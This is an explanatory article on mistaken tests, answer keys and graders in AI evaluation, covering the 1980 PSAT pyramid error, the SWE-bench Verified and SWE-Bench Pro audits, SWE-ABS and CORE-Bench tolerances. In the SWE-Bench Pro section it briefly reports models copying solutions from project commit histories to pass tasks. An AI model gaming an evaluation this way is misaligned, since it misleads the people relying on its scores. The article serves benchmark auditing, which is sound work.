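# When the correctness rule is wrong: mistaken tests, answer keys and specifications in judging AI systems

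## What a correctness rule is and the ways it can be wrong

A correctness rule is a standard for deciding whether an answer is right. People who build or evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) write rules such as tests that a program must pass, lists of expected answers to exam questions, policies that a customer service agent must follow, and formal statements that a proof must establish. Developers use these rules to measure what a system can do and to train it. Some rules contain mistakes, and others leave out good solutions that their authors did not foresee. Such rules can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

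### The pyramid question

School exams had the same trouble long before AI. In October 1980, about 830,000 American students took the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test (PSAT), which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) administered. Question 44 of the mathematics part showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base. Every face except the square was an equilateral triangle of the same size. Students had to work out how many exposed faces the solid would have if a triangular face of one pyramid were placed exactly on a triangular face of the other. The options ran from five to nine.

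The answer key gave seven as the number of faces on the solid formed by joining a triangular pyramid to a square pyramid. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains that this answer comes from counting the pyramids' nine faces and subtracting the two hidden by joining them. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five. According to TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, he got 48 of the 50 questions right by the official marking and built a model to defend his answer to this one. His answer was correct. Two faces of the triangular pyramid meet at an angle of about 70.5 degrees, and two neighboring triangular faces of the square pyramid meet at about 109.5 degrees, so the angles add up to exactly 180. Along two edges of the join, therefore, a face of one pyramid continues in the same plane as a face of the other. Each of these pairs becomes a single flat face, which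 reduces the total from seven to five.

ETS accepted Lowen's answer and raised almost 250,000 scores by one to ten points, at a cost of $110,000, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time in *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. The article was about a third answer, found by Lawrence Denenberg, a doctoral student in applied mathematics. He had placed one pyramid inside the other and counted eight faces, which was also one of the options. An ETS spokesman agreed that this was correct but refused to credit it, saying the test was for "the general student" and not for mathematicians. Another official said ETS had meant test-takers to assume the pyramids were solid, although "nothing in the question was there to indicate that."

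### Intent, written rule and checker

The marking of question 44 involved an intent, a written rule and a checker. The *intent* is what the author of a rule wanted to accept and reject, whether or not anyone wrote it down. ETS wanted to credit students who could count the faces of two solid pyramids joined together. The *written rule* is the text, specification, formal statement or rubric meant to express the intent. Here it was the wording of the question and the answer "seven" in the key. The *checker* is the program or person that applies the written rule to an answer. The checker at ETS correctly compared each student's choice with the key, but the written rule was faulty. The key had the wrong number, and the question did not say that the pyramids were solid. ETS corrected the number but not the omission.

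Lowen's answer met the intent, but the checker marked it wrong, which is a *false rejection*. In a *false acceptance*, the checker marks an answer right although it fails the intent, as happened for the students who chose seven. Software testers call the first error a "false alarm" and the second a "miss" (*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*).

A rule with a requirement that was not intended is *over-strict* and causes false rejections. A rule that lacks an intended requirement is *over-lenient* and causes false acceptances. The key to question 44 was both, because it rejected five and accepted seven. The key to another October 1980 item, on the full SAT, was only over-strict. Test-takers had to find the row of numbers that contained the square of an integer and the cube of a different integer. The key listed the row with 9 and 8, which are 3² and 2³. Michael Galligan,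 also 17, pointed out that the row with 4 and 8 qualifies too, because 4 is the square of −2. Math Lair credits both discoveries to a recent New York law that let test-takers see the questions and official answers after the exam.

Test makers sometimes correct a fault by removing the question. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reported that in May 1982 three students separately showed that an SAT question listed no correct option, and that the College Board, which sponsors the test, rescored 300,000 papers without it.

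### Two positions in a list

A small programming task shows how the three parts can fail separately. An author writes, "Given a list of numbers and a target, return the positions of two numbers that add up to the target," and attaches one test, with the list 2, 7, 4, 5 and the target 9. The expected output is [0, 1], because 2 + 7 = 9 and programmers count positions from zero. A program returns [2, 3], which is also correct because 4 + 5 = 9, but it fails because the test accepts only [0, 1].

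Perhaps the fault is in the intent. The author pictured lists with a single matching pair and never considered ties, so what the author wanted here is unsettled until somebody asks. If the author accepts [2, 3], the verdict was a false rejection. If the author says that only the earliest pair will do, the program failed a requirement that nobody had thought of when it ran.

Suppose instead that the author wanted the earliest pair all along. Then the mistake is in the written rule, because the program followed it and the rule doesn't specify which pair to return. The author can fix it by adding a tie-break or by excluding ties. LeetCode's *Two Sum*, the well-known version of the exercise, excludes ties by stating that each input has exactly one solution. It also allows the answer in any order.

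Even with that wording, a bad checker can reject a correct program. On a list with one matching pair, a program may print [1, 0] where the expected output is [0, 1]. Both the intent and the wording allow this, but a checker that compares the outputs character by character will reject it. It may also reject [0,1] because the space is missing.

The remedy is to test the conditions of the task and ignore the reference answer, which is the answer or code that the author supplied as correct. For a list a of length n and a target T, such a checker accepts positions i and j when

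- both lie between 0 and n − 1,
- i ≠ j, and
- a[i] + a[j] = T.

Programming contests have long used custom checkers of this kind. *AutoCode* (2025) lists the usual reasons for them: a problem may accept any valid path through a network, a decimal answer within a tolerance such as one part in a million, or "YES" as well as "Yes". In *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems with language models, the model that writes the checker is told never to read the reference answer.

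A repair of this sort can make the rule over-lenient. If the author forgets the condition i ≠ j, then for the list 3, 2, 4 and the target 6 the checker accepts [0, 0], which uses the same 3 twice. The author's original single test was over-lenient as well as over-strict. A program that prints [0, 1] for every input passes it, because a finite set of examples does not determine a rule.

Ties of this kind are common. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CodeElo* that about 30% of competition problems have no unique correct output. About a quarter of the validation problems DeepMind used to test its program-writing system AlphaCode had several correct outputs, but the checker compared answers only with the one that most human solutions gave. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) acknowledges that this can understate the system's performance.

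*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the tests in CodeContests, a large public collection of contest problems, against 1.72 million human submissions already labeled correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct programs. One cause was missing custom checkers. Another was invalid test input, as only 67% of the collection's machine-generated test cases satisfied the constraints in their own problem statements. The collection's tests can also be too lenient. Quan and colleagues cite figures from AlphaCode's developers that about 4% of the programs that pass all the tests are still wrong and about 42% are too slow.

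Some evaluators leave such problems out. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), for example, excluded every problem that needs a custom checker. This prevents one source of false rejections, but the score no longer covers a large class of ordinary problems. Quan and colleagues instead submitted each program to the contest site Codeforces and used the site's verdict.

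### The oracle problem

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a right output from a wrong one. In software testing, a procedure for doing this is called a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* gives the classic account. People often write a program to find an answer they do not know, so they have no oracle to check its output. In other cases an oracle exists in principle but is impractical to use. Weyuker also considered testers who are mistaken about what the output should be, as ETS was.

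In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues formalize two ways an oracle can be wrong. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts a behavior a, and let G(a) mean that the behavior is actually correct. The oracle is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), meaning it makes no false acceptances. It is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), meaning it makes no false rejections. G stands for "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases nobody has access to it, so an evaluator can only compare one fallible oracle with another. The labels on the 1.72 million submissions, for example, are themselves verdicts from an earlier checker.

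Answers to the two-positions task are easy to check, because checking a pair takes one addition. If the question were instead "how many pairs add up to the target?", a tester couldn't tell by looking whether 4,817 or 4,816 was correct. The tester can write a slow, simple program that counts every pair and compare its results with those of the program being tested on short lists, but both programs may rest on the same misunderstanding. The tester can also check a known relationship between runs, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, adding 1 to every number in the list and 2 to the target must leave the count unchanged. This check catches some faults without requiring the true count, but a program that always answers zero would pass it.

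When such methods run out, Barr and colleagues observe, the last source of information is a person with informal expectations and knowledge of the subject. Even answers from a large number of people may not reveal a wrong key. Howard Wainer of ETS examined the answers that almost 830,000 students had given to the pyramid question, and concluded in *Pyramid Power* (1981) that detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue that the key was wrong. ETS had even used the question before, on a 1979 SAT, but finding the error required someone to think about the geometry.

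### Unit tests, benchmarks, proof checkers and rewards

A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expects. The test above would call the two-positions function with 2, 7, 4, 5 and 9 and report a failure unless the result equals [0, 1]. Programmers collect many such tests into a suite and run it after every change, mainly to find out whether they have broken something. Evaluators of AI systems adopted the practice for a different purpose, to decide whether a model's code solves a task. A test that suits its author's own solution may then be run on a solution that is structured very differently.

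A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking each answer, and the score is usually the share of answers marked correct. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as a common measuring instrument, most useful when time, expertise or money is short. Errors in the marking rule distort the score. If the answer key for a 100-question benchmark is wrong on five questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95, and a system that repeats the key's mistakes can score higher.

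A *formal proof checker* leaves much less to judgment. Lean, the one used most often in recent AI work, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proofs. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in Lean itself. But the statement may not be the one anyone intended to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists human error in the theorem statement as something that can go wrong even after the strictest check it describes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove something that is not the Riemann hypothesis. A *misformalization* is a formal statement that does not match the intended informal one. For example, someone could state in Lean that a program finds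 i and j with a[i] + a[j] = T whenever a valid pair exists, forget to require i ≠ j, and write a valid proof about a program that answers [0, 0].

In *reinforcement learning*, a correctness rule shapes the system itself. The system makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Wang and colleagues gave +1 to a program that passed all unit tests and −1 to any other. Their method then subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four programs solve the two-positions task, three with the listed pair and one with the valid pair that the test omits. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. The three listed answers each end up with about +0.58 and the unlisted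 one with about −1.73, so training makes the unlisted answer less likely even though it is equally correct.

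## SWE-bench: unit tests that reject working code

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems repair real software. It appeared in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Most of the systems that attempt it are *agents*, language models connected to tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. AI companies came to report scores on a screened version, SWE-bench Verified, whenever they released a new model. OpenAI also used it to track whether its models were becoming dangerously capable of working on their own. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that many of the benchmark's tests reject working code.

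### How a task is built

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a fault or request a feature by opening an *issue*. A contributor with a fix submits a *pull request*, which contains the changed code and usually some new unit tests. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a pull request resolved.

The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, and it has to produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the files. It sees neither the tests nor the contributor's patch, which serves as the reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of hidden tests used to grade the agent's patch. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the contributor's version, so they check whether the patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second group pass on both versions, so they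 check whether the patch breaks anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The agent is meant to resolve the issue. The written rule is the issue text together with the hidden tests. The contributor wrote those tests to show that their own patch worked and to catch anyone who broke it later, not to judge other people's solutions. A test written for that purpose can call a new function by the name the contributor chose, or compare an error message word for word. A programmer who starts from the issue alone cannot know the name or the message.

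A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how far the tests can depart from the issue. A user noticed that one function accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it, and asked why. An agent could reasonably make the option work. The project's contributors instead decided to abandon it, and the hidden test requires a warning that says so in the exact words they agreed on in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot see.

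In 2024 OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. They had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task's faults from 0 to 3, and a single rating of 2 or 3 excluded the task. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and the screening excluded 68.3% in all. From the roughly 540 left, OpenAI selected the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

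OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of this increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed tasks whose tests rejected almost every correct patch.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, and published its findings that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

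OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team rechecked every reported fault. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need, which OpenAI called "narrow" tests. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description never mentioned, which it called "wide" tests. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Both narrow and wide tests are over-strict in the sense used here, because they reject code that meets the description.

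These shares come to about 49, 26 and 7 problems, or 82 in total. That is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and it is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

The 59.4% figure cannot be applied to the whole set. The sample was made up of problems that troubled o3, and a problem whose tests reject correct code is likely to trouble any model, so the sample has a larger share of faulty problems than the whole set. If 59.4% of all 500 problems were close to impossible, an honest solver could hardly score more than 41%, yet o3 consistently solved the 362 problems outside the sample, or 72% of the set. Those 362 may still have faults, because their tests accept o3's patches but might reject a different correct patch or accept a wrong one.

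Even 82 faulty problems could limit the top scores. If passing each of them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. That is less than three points above the record at the time, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

### Two faulty tasks

Pylint, a tool for inspecting Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. In the issue behind task pylint-4551, a user pointed out that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String" for a variable declared as text. The contributor who fixed this created a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name.

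Suppose an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_hint`, or adds it to an existing function. The diagrams come out right, but the test file tries to import `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist, so Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in that file. According to OpenAI, many valid solutions fail this way. The issue asked for a change in the diagrams, which a test could have checked directly by running pyreverse on a small class and examining the output.

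The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

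The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and extended the function to non-prime values of p. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the description given to the agent includes only the one about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

In the SymPy task, the user described a real fault, and the contributor was right to test everything in the pull request. The task became unfair when the benchmark paired tests for three issues with the description of only one. The benchmark's maintainers could fix the task by giving the agent all three descriptions or by removing the tests for the other two issues.

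### Memorization as a way past unfair tests

Some models passed tests of this kind anyway. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released before the audit, solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One explanation is *contamination*, meaning that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or their solutions. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects that many AI developers use for training, so a model may have seen the contributor's patch.

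A test that depends on an unstated detail measures programming skill poorly, but passing it can be good evidence of memorization. Suppose a model working only from the issue would guess the required name 2% of the time, while a model that had seen the patch would supply it 90% of the time. A pass is then 45 times as likely if the model has seen the patch, so an evaluator who initially put the probability of that at 10% should raise it to about 83%. On a fair test, a model might pass 60% of the time without having seen the patch and 90% of the time after seeing it. A pass would then raise the probability from 10% to only about 14%.

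The inference is weaker when the missing detail is easy to guess. For example, `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might create it without being told to.

For django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, there is evidence of prior knowledge besides the pass itself. The tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 referred to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and identified the code it was given as a development version of 4.1. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1. The model was drawing on knowledge of release notes that did not exist when the contributor wrote the fix, an advantage it could have had without memorizing the patch.

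OpenAI also searched for memorized patches directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, reference patch and tests, then had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each response revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away, and OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples they published.

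All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and Gemini produced parts of a Django task's description and patch when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of memorized tasks, so the effect on each model's score is unknown.

When a model passes by recalling a patch, the verdict on its code may be correct, since the patch resolves the issue, but the pass is not evidence of skill. Over-strict tests make this problem worse because they can reject working code from a more skilled model that has never seen the patch. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

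### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had already tried to deal with both problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Their benchmark, built at Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. To reduce contamination, they took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licenses, which they expected AI companies to avoid as training data, and bought private code from startups for another part.

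To reduce false rejections, SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent more information about what the tests expect. People wrote requirements for each task and, where necessary, listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalog of books. The requirements name the function that must fetch the data, `stage_from_google_books`. If a test checks for an exact log message, the requirements include the message. The same approach would have repaired pylint-4551, although the agent would then be following a contributor's choice that the user who opened the issue had no reason to care about.

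GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this information and 8.4% without it. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with it and 8.2% without it. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to false rejections. These probably explain only part of it, because a list of requirements also makes the work easier by telling the agent what to build. Someone would have to read the rejected patches to separate the two effects. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that correct solutions may still fail the tests even with the added information.

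Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of these 286, AI agents investigated each task several times, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken.

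| Review | Tasks in the benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of those reviewed | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 500 | 138 | about 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken covers the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified. The table does not prove that the newer benchmark is worse, because OpenAI selected its tasks for review differently and counted more kinds of fault.

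The SWE-Bench Pro audit sorted the faults into four kinds:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details of the implementation that the instructions leave out;
- underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer;
- misleading prompts, which point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests;
- low-coverage tests, which check so little of the request that an incomplete fix can pass.

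Low-coverage tests let incorrect code pass, while the other faults mainly cause correct code to fail. OpenAI attributes many of these faults to where the tasks came from. The original issues and pull requests are part of a conversation between people, and their tests exist "to validate a specific change".

The pass rate suggests that many broken tasks were still passable. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers' review leaves 482 tasks that nobody judged broken, so such a model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Low-coverage tests, correct guesses or memorized patches could explain some of these passes. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of earlier and later changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*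 reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of this copying.

### AI agents as auditors

The investigator agents could open the project's files, run the tests and study the models' failed attempts. This access matters because a vague instruction can still be fair. If every similar function in a project follows the same naming pattern, a good programmer can infer the name of a new one. An auditor who reads only the issue and the tests may wrongly conclude that a requirement is missing.

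In 74% of the tasks where the agents reported a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs. The engineers called more tasks broken and more often found several faults in the same task. The two groups disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the agents were conservative. Overly lenient tests may also be harder for agents to notice, because a wrongly accepted attempt, unlike a failed one, leaves no error message to investigate.

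OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because its own models compete on these benchmarks, but others had found similar problems before its July audit. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. A random sample represents the whole set better than a sample of suspicious tasks, and in this one the most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always provide an address, so code that still requires one can pass.

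The same reviewer found a task that accepts only wrong code. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should return true when a value is *not* in a list. The contributor's version mistakenly did the opposite, and the tests require its output. For the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the right answer is "true", but the test requires "false". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests. Like the original key to the pyramid question, these tests are both over-strict and over-lenient.

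The data company Datacurve also examined SWE-Bench Pro and found that the automated verdicts were wrong in roughly one-third of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve had a conflict of interest because it was promoting a rival benchmark.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard include a public "audit trail" with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A buyer could then see whether a model still leads without the disputed tasks.

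### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also accept broken code, which inflates scores. In *SWE-ABS* (ICML 2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests and reran the patches against them.

Their method starts with the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. GPT-5 writes additional tests and looks for any that depend on peculiarities of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them to check the behavior instead. It then adds tests for lines of code connected with the patch that no test has run yet.

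Next, GPT-5 writes *mutants*, altered versions of the reference patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the existing tests. In one Astropy task, for example, a file reader should recognize the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant recognized only "NO" and "no", but it passed because the original tests didn't include "No". When a wrong mutant passes, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. Some mutants turn out to be correct, and if one of these fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible. Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves the same as the reference patch, and human reviewers agreed with the result for 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

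The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent, which combined the coding tool TRAE with ByteDance's model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. An earlier project, UTBoost, had found weak tests for only 10 of the 500 problems, while SWE-ABS found them for 251, so the number of false acceptances found evidently depends on how thoroughly evaluators search.

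Some of the rejected patches had plain mistakes. One Django task concerned the "Save as new" button, which should appear for users with permission to add records. An agent's patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them, so they missed the error.

Other rejections are easier to dispute. In another Django task, 25 patches sent a database password to a separate program without converting it to text. The original test used a text password, and the new one used a number. The conversion prevents an error with numeric passwords, but an evaluator could reasonably question whether the issue required supporting them.

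Strengthening a test can also make it too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 new test suites by hand and found that 53 enforced details of the reference patch. One issue concerned a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displayed a certain kind of data. The reference patch happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit. The researchers corrected the 53 suites before calculating their main results. With those problems excluded, the remaining tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

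SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed. For 97 of them, stronger tests rejected patches that the original tests had accepted. Under the original tests, the top agent scored far lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, so a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had already passed, so the corrected score of 62.2% removes credit for wrong code but adds none for correct code that the original tests had rejected. The top agent's count fell from 394 problems to 311. The agent had failed another 106 problems on the original tests, and some of these may be among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. Someone would have to review the 106 patches to learn how many were wrongly rejected.

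## CORE-Bench: numerical tolerances and unexpected methods

CORE-Bench measures whether AI agents can rerun the analysis behind a scientific paper and get the same results. Unlike SWE-bench, which reused tests that programmers had written for another purpose, it has questions that a team at Princeton University wrote specifically to test agents. The team ran every paper's code to get the answers. The checker still rejected correct answers because it allowed for little besides random variation between runs.

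### The task

For *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) chose 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code and data in a form that others can run. They kept only papers whose code finished within 45 minutes and gave similar results each time. One rejected paper's code produced a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

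Of the 90 papers, 45 are for developing agents and 45 are for testing them. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code, the data and a file of instructions. It must install the right software libraries, work out which command to run, and find the results in the output. It then answers between one and eight questions, such as "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10." Some questions are about a detail of a chart, such as the label of the green line.

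CORE-Bench is meant to credit an agent that runs a paper's code properly and finds the right result, whether or not the paper's conclusions are true. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

### The grading rule

To get the reference answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand. When the answer is a number, the checker takes the mean of the three results and their standard deviation, s, and accepts any answer within

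mean ± 4.303 × s × √(4/3).

This range is a 95% prediction interval. If results follow a bell curve, a new run of the same code should land inside it 95% of the time. The 4/3 is the sum of 1, for the scatter of the new run, and 1/3, for the uncertainty in a mean of only three runs. The factor 4.303 comes from Student's t distribution. It would be 1.96 with a very large number of runs, but three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary, so the formula uses a larger factor to widen the range.

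Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The mean is 0.82 and s is 0.01, so the margin is 4.303 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.05. The checker accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87.

A range this wide can be too lenient. If the same table gives another model's accuracy as 0.79, an agent that copies the wrong row will pass. The rule is also designed so that about one correct run in 20 falls outside the interval and is wrongly rejected. If a task has four such questions whose answers vary independently, the rule would fail about 19% of correct runs.

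Neither problem affects much of the benchmark, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs.

### When all three runs agree

For the other 164 questions, the three runs gave the same answer. If that answer is a number, s and the margin are both zero, and the checker accepts only an exact match. The rule was therefore strictest where the result was most certain. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which the checker rejected an agent's answer of "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", a difference of about 0.005%. In the example with accuracies around 0.82, the checker would accept an answer that was off by 6%.

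Even an agent that doesn't round can fail an exact match. Computers store most decimals as approximations, so the order of a calculation can change the last digit. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A newer version of a library may add the same numbers in a different order.

The team had meant the intervals to cover rounding as well as random noise. But the three runs showed only how much the code's output varied under the team's own setup. An agent's answer could also differ because of how it rounded a number, which library versions it installed, or which of two output files it read.

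Three identical results do not prove that the answer is fixed. If one line of a chart comes out highest in 80% of runs and another in the remaining 20%, three runs will agree about 52% of the time. The Princeton team later found such a task. Three runs had given the same answer, but several agents failed the task without any apparent mistake. The team ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change.

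### The December 2025 review

In November 2025 the Princeton team tested Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from Anthropic, on CORE-Bench Hard. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's own *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and told the team about a much higher score and several grading errors. The team spent three days checking these results, and one of its members, Sayash Kapoor (2025), announced the outcome in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

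Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78% (from 19 to 35 of 45 tasks). The grading rule stayed the same, so none of this gain came from regrading (changing a recorded score after reviewing the answer or the rule). The team then reviewed the failures by hand, accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks, and removed a ninth task, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. This raised the score to 95% without any change to the agent or its answers.

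About two-thirds of the increase from 42% to 95% came from the change of scaffold. Anthropic's account combines that change with the grading fixes into one jump, which could lead readers to think that bad grading had hidden more than half of the model's ability.

The published counts differ by one task. Adding eight passes to 35 gives 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, but the team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 95.5%, which is 42 out of 44. The leaderboard figure matches Kapoor's statement that the agent still failed two tasks. The counts would agree if the removed task had been one of the original 35 passes, but Kapoor does not explain the difference.

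Claude Code did not help every model. These are the automatic scores, before any regrading:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Kapoor was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Each score comes from a single run, so chance could explain a gap of a few tasks, but would hardly explain one of 16.

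The leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 failed 17 tasks with the same scaffold, and some of those may also be false rejections. Comparing Opus 4.5's validated 95% with Sonnet 4.5's 62% would therefore mix two grading rules, while Opus 4.5's original 78% is at least comparable with that 62%. Kapoor also doesn't report checking the 35 tasks that Opus 4.5 had already passed, where finding errors would have lowered its score. Carlini worked for the company whose model benefited, but the Princeton team made the decision to regrade.

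### Why weaker agents hid the faults

When CORE-Bench came out in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. Agents often got stuck installing software libraries and never produced a result, so in those runs there was no correct answer for the checker to reject by mistake.

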